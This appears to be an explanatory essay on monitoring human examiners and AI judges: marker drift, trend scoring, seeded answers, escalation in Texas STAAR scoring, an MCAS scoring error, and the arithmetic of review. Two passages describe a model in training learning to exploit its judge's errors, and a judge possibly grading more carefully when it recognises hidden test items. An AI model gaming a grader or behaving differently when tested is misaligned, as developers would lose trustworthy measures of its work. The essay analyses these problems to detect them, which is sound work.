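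Studies of individual examiners over several years give mixed results. Lunz and O'Neil found that most kept a similar level of severity over ten years, even though they were retrained before each session. In an oral exam for health professionals, other researchers found a moderate correlation between examiners' severity in different years, with large changes for about a fifth of them. *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination* (2020) followed markers of the writing paper in a national English exam from 2002 to 2014. Individual markers' severity varied enough that it was difficult to predict from one exam to the next.

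This matters if a board wants to correct scores using an old estimate of a marker's severity. In *An Examination of Rater Drift Within a Generalizability Theory Framework*, Harik, Clauser and colleagues (2009) studied such corrections in a clinical skills exam for US medical licensing. They found that a correction could lose much of its value within months, and in some cases made scores worse.

A short calculation shows how a correction can do harm. Let the variance of severity among examiners be *v*, both when the board measures it and later, and let *r* be the correlation between an examiner's severity at the two times. If the board does nothing, severity adds an error with variance *v* to the later marks. If it subtracts the old estimate, the variance of the error that remains is:

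2*v*(1 − *r*)

| Correlation between old and new severity | Severity variance left after correction |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 100% |
| 0.3 | 140% |

When the correlation falls below 0.5, the board would do better to leave the marks alone than to apply the full correction. It could also apply only part of the correction. Multiplying the old estimate by *r* before subtracting it leaves a variance of *v*(1 − *r*²), which is never more than *v*. But the board has to measure the examiners again to find *r*.

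Drift by individual markers has less effect on the results of a whole testing program, because much of it cancels out. In *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program*, the testing company Measurement Inc. summarizes research on its field. In that research, mathematics marking was fairly stable, while markers became slightly more severe on short English answers. Essay marking became harsher on some criteria and more lenient on others. Altogether, drift moved students' final scores by less than one point on scales 432 to 582 points long.

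Rhead and colleagues found that marking consistency in England was stable between 2013 and 2017. On six-mark questions in seven subjects, there was little change in how often examiners gave exactly the definitive mark or in how often they came within one mark of it.

This suggests that examiners follow their principal examiner well, but it doesn't show that the standard stayed the same. If a principal examiner became harsher and the whole team followed, the agreement rate would not change. Some drift is tolerable in English exams because boards write new questions each year and set the grade boundaries after the marking. A survey that tracks a country's progress by reusing questions doesn't have that protection, so if its markers become harsher, students will appear to be learning less.

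### How trend scoring works

Surveys deal with this problem through trend scoring, in which current markers re-mark answers from an earlier year. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, which tests samples of American students, is a good example. As of 2009, it worked roughly like this:

1. In the first year, markers score the students' answers to a question. A second marker scores some of the same answers, to show how closely markers agree within that year. The share is 5 percent in large state samples and 25 percent in smaller national ones.
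2. NAEP keeps a pool of these answers and their scores, and gives the same question to new students in a later year.
3. The scoring software shows the later markers answers from the old pool.
4. NAEP compares the new scores for the old answers with the original ones. The answers haven't changed, so a consistent difference points to the markers.

NAEP's trainers are responsible for keeping their teams from drifting, for example by giving them sets of calibration answers. If the scoring still changes, the survey can adjust the results statistically. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking* describes this for a US state test, where markers re-scored the first year's answers before the researchers put the two years on one scale. In more serious cases, a survey may have to treat the question as new or drop it.

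Agreement across years can be very high when answers are short. In 2019, markers for TIMSS, an international survey of mathematics and science, gave the same score as the previous markers to 97 percent of fourth-grade mathematics answers on average. Agreement on individual questions ranged from 87 to 100 percent, according to the TIMSS & PIRLS International Study Center's *TIMSS 2019 Trend Scoring Reliability for Human Scored Items*. On a one-mark question with 97 percent agreement, drift could have changed the average for those answers by at most 0.03 marks, and only if every disagreement went in the same direction.

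When agreement is lower, the choice of old answers can make marking seem to drift when it hasn't. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025) give a deliberately extreme example in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*. Markers give every answer a 1 or a 2 at random, with equal probability in both years, so the marking hasn't changed. Of the 100 old answers chosen for re-marking, 90 originally got a 2, for an average of 1.9. The new markers give half of them a 1 and half a 2, for an average of 1.5, and so seem harsher by 0.4. If 80 of the 100 answers had originally got a 1, the same markers would seem more lenient by 0.3.

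Real markers are much better than a coin toss, but the problem remains in a milder form, because some high scores are partly luck.

Donoghue and Sgammato solve this by using the second scores from the original year. For example, for answers that first got a 2, they compare the later markers' scores with the scores second markers gave such answers at the time. Luck affects both sets equally, so a difference between them suggests real drift. They do this for each original score and combine the results. In a large simulation, this method detected drift well, while the usual comparison of averages was misleading. They note that the same problem arises when a new version of an automated scoring system replaces an old one.

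### When a new version replaces an AI judge

Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer AI judges on the 977 Portuguese essays. In every pair, the newer model's average score differed significantly from the older one's.

| Change of model | Change in average score (out of 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to Sonnet 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | −19 |
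| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

Replacing an AI judge is more like replacing an examiner than like one examiner drifting over time. A developer can't predict the next change in marking from the last one, since Sonnet became more lenient in one update and much harsher in the next. These changes are also large compared with the drift of a quarter or half a mark among the human markers of the 2008 writing test, although the scales are too different for an exact comparison.

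Agreement with the human scores clearly changed in four of the five pairs, improving in two and worsening in two. This contradicted Sunkavalli's prediction that the changes would be "silent," with severity moving while agreement stayed the same. But agreement did not clearly change when Llama became 71 points harsher, so a developer who watched only agreement could have missed that change.

A direct check on severity is simpler. The developer has the old and new versions score the same essays and tests whether the average difference is larger than chance would explain. In Sunkavalli's repeated simulations, the check detected each of the four larger changes at least 86 percent of the time with 20 essays, but it needed about 100 essays to detect the 19-point change reliably. Unlike a check on agreement, this check requires no human marks, though people still have to decide which version is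 closer to the right standard.

The number of essays depends on the size of the change, Δ, and on *s*, the standard deviation of the differences between the two versions' scores for an essay. For a 90 percent chance of detecting the change, a developer needs roughly:

10.5 × (*s*/Δ)² essays

In Sunkavalli's pairs, *s* ranged from 47 to 104 points. If *s* is 60, the developer needs about 20 essays to detect a 45-point change and about 105 to detect a 19-point change. The developer should decide how small a change would matter before choosing how many essays to check. A weekly check at the usual 5 percent threshold would also produce two or three false alarms a year even if the judge never changed.

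A developer who has found a change can correct for it with new anchors. If Sonnet 4.5 graded one group of students and Sonnet 4.6 graded an equally good group a year later, the second group would seem 133 points worse. Sunkavalli found that calibrating each version on 100 human-scored essays removed this false decline on average and left an error of no more than about 13 points in 95 percent of simulated cases.

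The old version may no longer be available when a developer needs it for comparison. Sonnet 4's provider withdrew it from Sunkavalli's account partway through the study. Having every judge score 12 fixed essays at intervals revealed the withdrawal within hours, but it couldn't restore access to the model. Developers should therefore save the current judge's scores for an anchor set while the judge is still available, choosing the essays at random or by their human marks. If they choose essays that the current judge scored highly, its replacement will look harsher than it is, as in Donoghue and Sgammato's example.

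All of these judges ran on one company's servers, so changes in the software that runs the models could have caused some of the differences. The cause matters little to a developer who rents a judge, because the scores have changed either way.

### Grading many essays in one prompt

When an AI judge grades each essay in a separate call, as in Sunkavalli's tests, it has no memory of the last essay, so contrast effects between essays are impossible. They become possible if a developer puts 20 essays into one prompt to save money, because the model can read the earlier essays and its own marks for them while it grades the later ones.

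AI judges appear to be sensitive to what else is in the prompt. In Sunkavalli's tests, scoring each criterion in a separate call reduced the halo effect, and reversing the order of the questions made some of Sachdeva and Boudol's models more severe. Both results concern several judgments about one piece of text, so they don't show how strongly one student's essay would affect the mark for another's.

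A developer can measure how neighboring essays affect an AI judge's marks with the design that Daly and Dickson-Markman used with human markers in 1982. They compared marks for the same essay when it followed good essays, poor essays or a mixture, and when markers read it alone. The developer could do this for every essay in an anchor set. They could also move each essay from the start of the prompt to the end, since a judge might become harsher or less attentive later in the prompt regardless of the neighboring essays' quality. If either change moves the marks by more than the developer can accept, the judge should grade one essay per call. Shuffling the essays and averaging several runs would also help, but that gives up much of the saving from grading essays together.

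### When the graded model learns the grader

A fixed grader can become less accurate if the work it grades changes. This happens when developers use a judge to train the model whose answers it scores. The model writes many answers, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind of answer that scored well. If the judge scores long answers slightly too high, the model will learn to write longer ones.

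Schools also teach to the test, but exam boards write new questions every year, and students can't submit thousands of answers and receive a mark for each, as a model in training can.

The error model from the start explains why scores can rise faster than quality. A judge's score is the quality of the answer plus the judge's error, so training that rewards high scores rewards both. If quality and error are independent and roughly normal, the share of an improvement in scores that reflects better work is:

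variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

Suppose that early in training, a model's answers vary in quality with a standard deviation of 4 marks, and the judge's stable errors have a standard deviation of 3. The developer generates 16 answers to a question and keeps the one the judge scores highest. On average, that answer's score will be 8.8 marks above the mean and its quality 5.7 marks above, so about 64 percent of the gain in score reflects better quality.

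Later, the model writes nearly every answer about as well as it can, and the standard deviation of quality falls to 1 mark. If the judge's errors still vary as much as before, the highest-scoring of 16 answers will score 5.6 marks above the mean but be only 0.6 marks better, so just 10 percent of the gain is now real. Quality can even fall if the features that raise the judge's scores, such as padding, make the answers worse.

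The fixed grader can also be an answer key. Skywork-Reward V2 reproduced most of the wrong labels in Land and Bikel's audit. If its developers tuned it to the benchmark, part of its high score came from learning the key's mistakes. Similarly, in Meta-Rewarding, a model trains on its own judgments and another language model measures the improvement, but the two may both reward some of the same flaws.

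The checks that catch a new version of a judge won't catch this problem, because the judge hasn't changed and still gives the old anchor essays the same marks. Averaging more runs doesn't help either, since the model has learned to exploit errors that the judge makes every time. The developer needs people to mark a fresh sample of the model's current answers at intervals during training, without seeing the judge's scores. If the judge's average has risen from 20 to 26 while the human average has risen from 20 to 22, four of the judge's six extra marks are probably error, provided the human markers' own standard hasn't drifted. Mixing some answers from the start of training into each sample would test for that drift, just as NAEP includes old answers among those it gives to new markers.

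## How monitoring catches bad markers, and what it misses

Training doesn't guarantee accurate marking, and an examiner's severity can change afterward, so exam boards keep checking examiners while they work. Checking a sample of answers can identify examiners who need retraining, but it corrects very few marks directly because most answers aren't in the sample.

### From seed to sanction

Seeds are pre-marked answers hidden in an examiner's work. They typically make up about 5 percent of that work, according to Rhead and colleagues, so an examiner marking 500 answers sees about 25. Some boards use answers to single questions as seeds, and others use whole scripts. The student who wrote a seed receives the definitive mark, whatever the examiners give it.

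The tolerance rises with the marks available. *Inside assessment* (Bimpeh, Hack and colleagues, 2019) lists AQA's standard tolerances, which run from zero on questions worth up to three marks to four on questions worth 21 to 30. A board also needs a fail rule, which sets how many seeds an examiner can mark outside tolerance before being given guidance, retrained or permanently stopped from marking.

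Pinot de Moira (2013) reviewed the literature in *Identifying Errant Markers* and found no statistical justification for any board's tolerances, and very little on how likely a given set of monitoring rules was to catch a bad marker. She therefore simulated the process.

### A hundred simulated markers

Pinot de Moira simulated markers using real differences between examiners' marks and a senior examiner's on two GCSE papers. The 2008 religious studies paper had 21 questions worth 83 marks in total, and the 2006 English paper had two essays worth 27 marks each. For each question, the simulation drew 1,000 differences at random from the real ones, as if a marker had marked 1,000 students, and repeated this 100 times to represent 100 markers.

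She then tried out monitoring rules on the first English essay, assuming that each marker had 500 answers to mark. This is how often the rules flagged a marker when the third failed seed triggered action:

| Share of answers that are seeds | Tolerance of 2 marks | Tolerance of 4 | Tolerance of 6 | Tolerance of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 73% | 4% |
| 5% | 100% | 97% | 15% | 0% |
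| 2% | 96% | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 34% | 4% | 0% | 0% |

With a tolerance of six, halving the sample from 10 to 5 percent cuts what Pinot de Moira calls the probability of identifying an "errant" marker from 73 to 15 percent. This does not necessarily mean that a 5 percent sample misses 85 percent of bad markers.

The simulation contains no bad markers, so that conclusion would be wrong. All 100 markers draw their errors from the same distribution and differ only by luck. A marker counts as errant because the rule flagged her. The figures are therefore the rates at which the rules flag ordinary markers, so 15 percent is better than 73. The 97 percent for a tolerance of four is the worrying figure, because that tolerance is AQA's later standard for a question of this size. If examiners in live marking disagreed with their seniors as much as these did, a board using that tolerance, a 5 percent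 sample and a limit of three failures would flag nearly everyone. However, the English marks came from an experiment run after live marking had finished, and seeds may be easier to mark than the essays in that experiment.

### Telling bad markers from unlucky ones

A short calculation shows what the rules would do if some markers really were worse. In the simulation, an ordinary marker's mark was more than six marks from the senior examiner's about 7 percent of the time. Suppose a bad marker fails three times as often, on 21 percent of seeds, and that each seed is an independent trial. The binomial distribution then gives the chance of at least three failures:

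| Sample | Seeds in 500 answers | Ordinary marker flagged | Bad marker flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50 | 69% | Over 99% |
| 5% | 25 | 25% | 92% |
| 2% | 10 | 3% | 35% |

The figures for ordinary markers only roughly match Pinot de Moira's, at 69 percent compared with her 73 and 25 percent compared with her 15, but it is still clear that a 5 percent sample catches most bad markers and also raises many false alarms. In a team of 100 with five bad markers, the rule would flag about all five and 24 ordinary markers, so team leaders would spend most of their time retraining people who had been unlucky.

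With 25 seeds, raising the limit to five failures would flag only 3 percent of ordinary markers but still 63 percent of the bad ones, or about three of each in the same team. Which rule is better depends on whether the board is more worried about a bad marker continuing or a good one losing a day to retraining.

Flagging also takes time. The bad marker in this example needs an average of 14 seeds to fail three. At one seed per 20 answers, she will have marked about 290 of her 500 answers by then. Stopping her protects only the remaining answers, unless the board also has someone re-mark her earlier work.

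Bimpeh asked how many seeds a board needs before it can be fairly sure about a marker. He used Bernstein's inequality, which limits how far an average is likely to stray from its expected value, even in small samples. For a question worth 21 to 30 marks, a board needs 32 to 65 seeds for 80 percent assurance and 74 to 150 for 99 percent. Bimpeh considers the numbers needed for 95 percent or more impossibly high.

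He tried the method on ten AQA markers and six questions. Each marker had marked about 20 seeds per question, which was too few for 80 percent assurance in 12 of the 60 marker-question combinations. The method flagged no one as inconsistent, not even a marker who had failed 9 of 26 seeds on a two-mark question with zero tolerance. An approach designed to raise few false alarms will miss a lot of doubtful marking, so a board should not treat "no strong evidence of a problem" as evidence that the marking is sound.

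### Checking markers against each other

Instead of using seeds, a board can compare two ordinary examiners' independent marks for the same answer and have a senior examiner settle large differences. Senior examiners then don't have to find and mark seeds before everyone else can start, which helps with long essays.

In Pinot de Moira's simulation, these peer checks raised more false alarms than seeds did. With a tolerance of six, a 10 percent sample and a limit of three failures, peer checks flagged practically every ordinary marker, while seeds flagged 73 percent. With a 5 percent sample, peer checks flagged 94 percent and seeds flagged 15 percent.

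With a tolerance of six marks, 20 percent of answers failed a peer check and only 7 percent failed a comparison with the senior examiner. Peer checks fail more often because the difference between two examiners contains both of their errors. If those errors are independent and equally large, the difference has a standard deviation √2, or about 1.4, times that of one examiner's difference from the senior. In three-quarters of the peer failures, the marker being checked was within six marks of the senior examiner, so the failure usually came from her partner's mark or from two acceptable marks on opposite sides of the senior's.

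Giving peers twice the tolerance overcompensates, because the differences grow by a factor of only 1.4. When Pinot de Moira doubled the tolerance, the ranking reversed. With a 1 percent sample and action after a single failure, peer checks with a tolerance of eight flagged 39 percent of markers, while seeds with a tolerance of four flagged 70 percent. Her figures support a smaller adjustment, since peer checks with a tolerance of six fail about as many answers as seeds with a tolerance of four (20 and 22 percent).

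The two systems are therefore about equally strict when the peer tolerance is roughly one and a half times the seed tolerance. Which one flags more markers depends mostly on how a board sets the tolerances. Whatever the tolerances, a seed shows which marker is out of line, provided that its definitive mark is right, while after a peer check someone still has to work out which marker it is.

### Why checking hardly improves the marks

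Pinot de Moira also tested how much tolerances could improve marking at best. She imagined a senior examiner re-marking every answer and replacing each mark that was outside tolerance. On the religious studies paper, this hardly changed how close students' totals were to the senior examiner's. On the English paper, it brought them much closer, but only because the tolerance of two was so tight that the senior examiner's marks replaced more than half of the originals.

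Real boards check perhaps one answer in 20, so at least 95 percent of marks stay unchanged. She concludes that sampling can identify markers for retraining but has little direct effect on reliability. The marks improve only if the retraining works or a better examiner takes over. She quotes the manufacturing expert W. Edwards Deming, who wrote that inspection "does not improve quality, nor guarantee quality."

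Splitting a paper between examiners improved the marks more than monitoring did. In the simulation, English students' totals were closer to the senior examiner's when different people marked the two essays than when one person marked the whole paper. A marker's severity affects every question she marks, so on a whole paper the effects add up. If severity has a standard deviation of *a* marks per question, and the other errors have one of *b*, the variance of the total for *n* questions is:

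- one marker: *n*²*a*² + *nb*²
- a different marker for each question: *na*² + *nb*²

If a paper has two essays, with *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, using two markers instead of one reduces the standard deviation of the total from 5.8 to 5.1 marks. On a paper with 20 short questions, with *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5, using 20 markers reduces it from 4.6 to 2.4. Pinot de Moira notes that the benefit is likely to be greater on papers with more questions.

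The number of questions also affects accuracy independently. In the simulation, nearly 80 percent of religious studies students got a total within 4 percent of the senior examiner's, but only about 40 percent of English students did. A board could make English marking look much better by replacing the essays with short questions, but the exam would no longer test whether students can write an essay. If a board splits a paper between markers, the same person should still see any answers that build on each other.

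### Finding severe markers without seeds

Software that sends answers to markers at random makes another check possible. The markers' average marks should be about the same, so a marker whose average is unusually low is probably severe. Bell, Bramley and colleagues tested this idea at Cambridge Assessment in *Quality control of marking*, using simulated marks for 3,200 students on a leisure and tourism exam. The exam had four questions, each with parts worth 4, 6, 6 and 9 marks.

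One simulation study compared a Rasch model with a much simpler model based on average marks. An exam board could run the simpler model repeatedly during live marking. The simulated markers ranged from 0.4 logits too lenient to 0.4 logits too severe. The Rasch model ranked them all correctly, and the simpler model made only a few small mistakes near the middle of the range. Both models also identified markers who were severe or lenient on just one question. These results probably somewhat overstate how well the models would perform on real marks, because the simulation generated its marks from a model closely related to the Rasch model. Neither model would detect severity shared by the whole team.

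Erratic markers were harder to find because their errors go in both directions, so their averages look normal. Bell and colleagues looked for markers whose marks were more spread out than other markers'. This worked on the four-mark questions and the first of the six-mark ones, though not always by a wide margin. It did not work on the parts that needed longer answers.

The size of the simulated errors helps explain why. The erratic marker changed about a third of the marks, nearly always by one mark, which adds about 0.33 to the variance. That would increase the variance by almost a quarter on one of the four-mark questions, where students' marks had a variance of 1.4, but by less than 5 percent on one of the nine-mark questions, where it was 7.2. Each marker had only about 270 answers to a nine-mark question, so chance alone would typically move the variance by about 9 percent.

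Exam boards could therefore rely largely on comparing averages to find severe markers, and use seeds and second marking to find erratic ones. Similarly, a developer who sends answers to several AI judges at random can detect differences in severity from the scores alone. The developer has to compare verdicts answer by answer to find a judge that is right on average but unreliable on individual answers.

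### Hidden tests for AI judges

A developer can also slip answers with trusted marks into an AI judge's work. These seeds cost little to run on a model, so the developer can use hundreds and avoid the small samples that make it hard to assess an examiner. But the results can look better than the judge's ordinary work for three reasons.

One problem is contamination. If the seeds come from a public benchmark, the judge may have seen them and their labels in training. Seeds that a developer wrote privately can also leak, for example if a company trains its next model on stored prompts. A judge that has memorized the answers will pass every seed but may still grade new work poorly.

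A judge could also recognize a seed without having seen it before. An exam board's seeds are real students' answers in the same format as the rest of an examiner's pile, but a developer's seeds may be tidier than real answers or all about the same length, and a model might grade more carefully when it detects those signs. The safest protection is to choose the test items at random after the judge has scored them, so that it can't treat them differently. People then mark the chosen items without seeing the judge's scores.

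The third problem is that seeds tend to be easier than ordinary work. Rhead and colleagues warn that when every examiner agrees on a seed from a question worth many marks, the answer may be blank. Suppose a judge is right on 98 percent of clear-cut answers and 70 percent of hard ones, and a fifth of the work is hard. Its real accuracy is 92.4 percent. If all the seeds are clear-cut, it will appear to be 98 percent accurate, and the developer will expect 20 errors in every 1,000 answers when there are really 76.

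A random sample includes hard answers in their natural proportion, but the developer needs marks from at least two people for each hard answer before counting a difference as the judge's mistake.

### Sending the doubtful cases to people

When answers are checked at random, human markers spend most of their time on ones the judge got right. With escalation, the judge gives its confidence in each verdict, and the doubtful ones go to a stronger judge or a person. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that uses human-labeled examples to choose a confidence threshold. The verdicts it keeps should then agree with people at a rate the developer has set in advance. The system starts with a cheap model and uses a more expensive one only when the cheap model's confidence is too low.

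The guarantee covers the average of the verdicts the system keeps, and only while new work resembles the examples used to set the threshold. The judge can still be confidently wrong about a group of answers. For example, an AI judge that consistently mistakes sarcasm for sincere opinion may assign high confidence to all of those verdicts, so it would not escalate them.

Texas uses both random checks and escalation, on a large enough scale to compare them. Since December 2023, a scoring engine has marked written answers in STAAR, the state's school tests. The engine is a statistical model that imitates human scores, and the state's education agency distinguishes it from generative AI such as ChatGPT. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023), the engine scores every answer written in English, people then rescore at least a quarter of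 them, and their scores are final. Only people score the Spanish tests.

The Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* gives the details for 9.7 million answers in reading and language arts. Human scorers received three groups, without the engine's scores:

- a random sample of about 10 percent
- answers with an unusual feature, such as many words the engine had not met in training
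- answers in the lowest tenth for the engine's confidence that its score would match a person's

The agency retrained the engine during the season and escalated an answer if either version's confidence was low, so it escalated about 16 percent of all answers for low confidence. In total, people scored 28.2 percent of answers and the engine alone scored the rest.

On short answers in the random sample, the engine exactly matched the final human score 87.1 percent of the time on average, while two human scorers agreed with each other 84.8 percent of the time. In the low-confidence group, the engine's agreement fell to 72.5 percent, so its confidence helped indicate which scores were doubtful.

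These figures also suggest that escalation misses about 60 percent of the disagreements. Outside the random sample, about 19 percent of the short answers that received an ordinary score were in the low-confidence group. With a disagreement rate of 27.5 percent, that group accounts for about 5 of the 12.9 percentage points of disagreement overall. The other 8 points must come from answers on which the engine was reasonably confident.

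The engine's score for an essay's ideas, out of six, differed from the human score by at least two points for about 10 percent of the random sample and 18 percent of the low-confidence group. By the same calculation, roughly 60 percent of these large disagreements were also outside the low-confidence group.

Human scorers found disagreements about three times as often in the low-confidence short answers as in the others, so escalating those answers was a good use of their time. Escalation still missed most of the disagreements, though some of these were surely the human scorer's mistake or a reasonable difference of opinion. The human scorers also agreed with each other less on the low-confidence answers (78.9 percent), so escalating a hard answer to one person doesn't guarantee a better score.

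A developer should therefore use escalation to correct scores and a random sample to measure accuracy. Measuring the Texas engine only on its low-confidence answers would greatly understate its accuracy, while using only its high-confidence answers would overstate it.

### Answers that nobody checks

One group of answers in Texas got neither kind of check. The engine automatically gave a zero to blank answers, refusals, essays of eight words or fewer, essays copied mostly from the test, and a few other categories, and the agency did not send these to human scorers. They made up about 10 percent of all essays and almost 16 percent of those in third grade. They also seem to have been left out of the random sample, since it was 9 percent of all essays but 10 percent of the essays outside this group.

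Most of the zeros were probably right, since eight words are rarely enough for an essay, but the agreement rates don't show whether they were. Expert scorers read thousands of answers that the engine had flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary and gave 97 to 100 percent of them zero. The agency is considering whether to stop sending these flagged answers to people. It could use some of the time saved to read a random sample of the automatic zeros.

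Scoring errors can go unnoticed in simple answers too. In 2026, content experts in Texas reviewed answers in which students type a number, a word or a short phrase, and about 27,200 students gained credit, The Texas Tribune reported. The scoring engine had not marked any of those answers. The agency gave "ferst" as an example of a response that didn't fit the original rules but could earn credit where the correct answer was "first."

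### What the Texas rescores show

School districts in Texas can pay to have a person rescore a test. In 2025 Dallas sent in 5,420 tests and 35 percent came back with higher scores, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025). Across the state, scores had changed on 28 percent of about 21,600 rescored tests by the end of July.

These percentages are poor estimates of how often the engine is wrong. Districts request reviews of scores that look too low, and the agency never lowers a score on review, so a second opinion will raise many scores even if the first was fair. In the 2024 random sample, the engine and the human scorers gave different marks for ideas on about 46 percent of essays. If the human mark was higher in half of those cases, rescoring essays at random would raise the ideas mark on about 23 percent of them. A court that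 rejected the districts' lawsuit over the scoring said that a rescore shows whether the engine and a person agreed, but not necessarily which was right.

The third-grade results are harder to explain this way. Of roughly 450 rescored third-grade tests from Dallas, 85 percent rose, and nearly 40 percent rose by at least four points on a ten-point scale. Statewide, about 70 percent of rescored third-grade tests went up. Districts may have been especially good at spotting scores that were too low in that grade, but the engine may also have had a fault on one third-grade question. The agency told The Austin Chronicle that it pauses scoring, reprograms the engine and rescores the affected answers if the engine stops matching human scores well enough. Checking the random sample for that question would settle the matter, since nobody chose those answers for seeming too low.

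### The error that a teacher found

Massachusetts had a clearer failure the same year. AI trained on human-scored examples scores most essays in the state's tests, and people also score 10 percent of the essays to check for discrepancies. In 2025 the system gave wrong scores to about 1,400 of 750,000 essays, as Boston.com reported in *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025).

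A teacher at an elementary school in Lowell found the error in mid-July. The state had released preliminary results so that districts could report problems, and the teacher noticed that some students' scores didn't fit their essays. A district official re-marked three of the essays. One was off by one point and another by two. The third had received zero out of seven, and she gave it a six. The district told the state, and the state's testing contractor, Cognia, investigated and had the affected essays rescored. The state described the cause only as a temporary technical issue and said it was resolved in early August.

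A 10 percent check should have had a good chance of finding this, since it would have included about 140 of the 1,400 essays if the errors were spread evenly. But those 140 would have been less than 0.2 percent of the 75,000 essays in the sample, far too few to visibly change an average agreement rate. To notice them, someone would have had to look at the largest individual disagreements, such as a zero from the machine and a six from a person. The fault may also have arisen after the human check or affected only essays outside the sample.

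Catching rare, severe errors requires different checks from finding a harsh marker. A developer can list the answers with the biggest gaps between the judge and the human markers and have someone read all of them, even if the average gap is small. Software can also flag implausible scores, such as a zero for a full-length essay, including on answers outside the sample that people marked. Neither check would take much effort.

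The teacher in Lowell knew what her students could do, which no random check could take into account. Complaints like hers are a valuable last safeguard, but an uneven one. In Texas a rescore costs $50 unless the score changes, and a Dallas principal doubted that parents at his school, most of whom have low incomes, would take that risk. When an AI judge grades another model's answers during training, usually nobody is in the teacher's position, so the developer has to look for absurd scores.

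## What a second look at a mark adds

Monitoring, escalation and complaints all lead to someone reviewing work that already has a mark. The review can correct a wrong mark, but it can also replace a sound mark with a worse one. Whether review improves marking depends on how often each happens, which depends on what the reviewer can see and what grounds she needs to change a mark.

### When review reduces error

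The arithmetic is easiest for verdicts that are simply right or wrong, such as pass or fail. Let *e* be the share of verdicts that the first marker gets wrong. The reviewer repairs a wrong verdict with probability *d* and spoils a right one with probability *f*. The share of verdicts that are wrong after the review is:

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose the first marker gets 100 of 1,000 verdicts wrong, and the reviewer corrects half of them. That leaves 50 errors. If she also wrongly changes 5 percent of the 900 right verdicts, she adds 45 errors, for a total of 95. If she wrongly changes 6 percent, she adds 54, for a total of 104, which is more than the 100 errors without review.

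One percentage point makes the difference because she sees nine right verdicts for every wrong one. Review reduces error only if:

*f* < *ed*/(1 − *e*)

For a reviewer who repairs half of the errors she sees, the limits are:

| First marker's error rate | Share of right verdicts the reviewer can spoil before review does harm |
|---|---|
| 30% | 21.4% |
| 20% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 2.6% |
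| 1% | 0.5% |

When the first marker is more accurate, the reviewer has fewer errors to fix and more correct marks to change by mistake, so the reviewer has to be more careful. If a developer upgrades an AI judge but keeps the old meta-judge, a review that used to help could therefore start to introduce more errors than it fixes.

A developer can test this without estimating *d* and *f* separately. When there are only two possible verdicts, review helps if more than half of the reviewer's changes are repairs, so people need to mark only a sample of the changed verdicts. A reviewer is still hard to assess when the share of repairs is close to half. In the first example, 50 of the 95 changes were repairs, or 53 percent, and reliably distinguishing that from 50 percent would take more than a thousand changed verdicts.

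### Do errors add up at every stage?

Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reach a gloomier result. They consider a sequence of *k* AI judges, each of which is wrong with probability *p*, and calculate the chance of at least one error:

1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For three judges that are each 85 percent accurate, this is 1 − 0.85³, or 0.39. They recommend using no more than three stages.

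The formula fits the paper's example, in which three judges check a hospital discharge summary, one for factual accuracy, one for medication safety and one for clear communication. No judge checks another's work, so the communication judge can't correct a wrong verdict on medication safety. If the judges' errors are independent, about 39 percent of summaries will get at least one wrong verdict.

A formula that counts every error as final doesn't suit a judge and a reviewer who consider the same question. The review formula gives the same answer only if the reviewer repairs no errors (*d* = 0) and spoils right verdicts as often as the first judge makes mistakes (*f* = *p*). If the first judge is wrong 15 percent of the time, and each reviewer repairs half of the errors and spoils 5 percent of the right verdicts, one review lowers the error rate to 11.8 percent and a second lowers it to 10.3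 percent. Further reviews would bring it toward *f*/(*d* + *f*), or 9.1 percent. Even that is optimistic, because an error that one reviewer has missed is probably harder than average for the next one to spot.

The healthcare review also has a formula for judges who tend to make mistakes on the same cases. The text says this correlation increases the compound error, but with the suggested correlation of 0.6 the formula gives 0.19, half the original figure. A decrease is correct, because when the three judges make mistakes on the same summaries, fewer summaries contain a mistake. But shared mistakes make a reviewer less useful, because she can't correct an error she would have made herself.

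### What examiners do when they can see the first mark

In 1975, McVey studied the marking of university scripts in electronic engineering. Meadows and Billington quote his conclusion that a second examiner who can see the first one's marks tends to "lock" to them. McVey worried that examiners did this without knowing the first examiner's identity or experience.

Murphy measured the effect in 1979, in an experiment that Ofqual's *Research into alternative marking review processes for exams* (2015) summarizes. Two senior examiners re-marked 100 scripts with the original marks and comments on them and 100 clean ones. The correlation with the original marks was 0.94 when the examiners could see them and 0.87 when they couldn't. Cambridge Assessment made a similar comparison in an experiment published in 2007, using 200 scripts each from GCSE classical Greek and GCSE English. These are the average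 differences between the senior examiners' marks and the original ones:

| Exam | First mark hidden | First mark visible |
|---|---|---|
| Murphy's exam | 5.51 | 2.74 |
| Classical Greek (out of 60) | 1.97 | 0.67 |
| English (out of 40) | 5.64 | 1.84 |

In English, seeing the first marks also hid a difference in severity. The senior examiners averaged 3.2 marks more than the original examiners on clean scripts, but only about 0.7 more when they could see the original marks. A board that relied on the marks given with the originals visible would have thought that the two groups applied the same standard.

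Other studies found less influence from the first examiner's marking. Newton removed the marks from GCSE mathematics scripts but left the first examiner's comments, ticks and crosses, and found that these had no significant effect on agreement. That could mean examiners anchor mainly on the number, but Wilmut compared scripts with everything removed, with only the marks removed, and with nothing removed, and found no difference.

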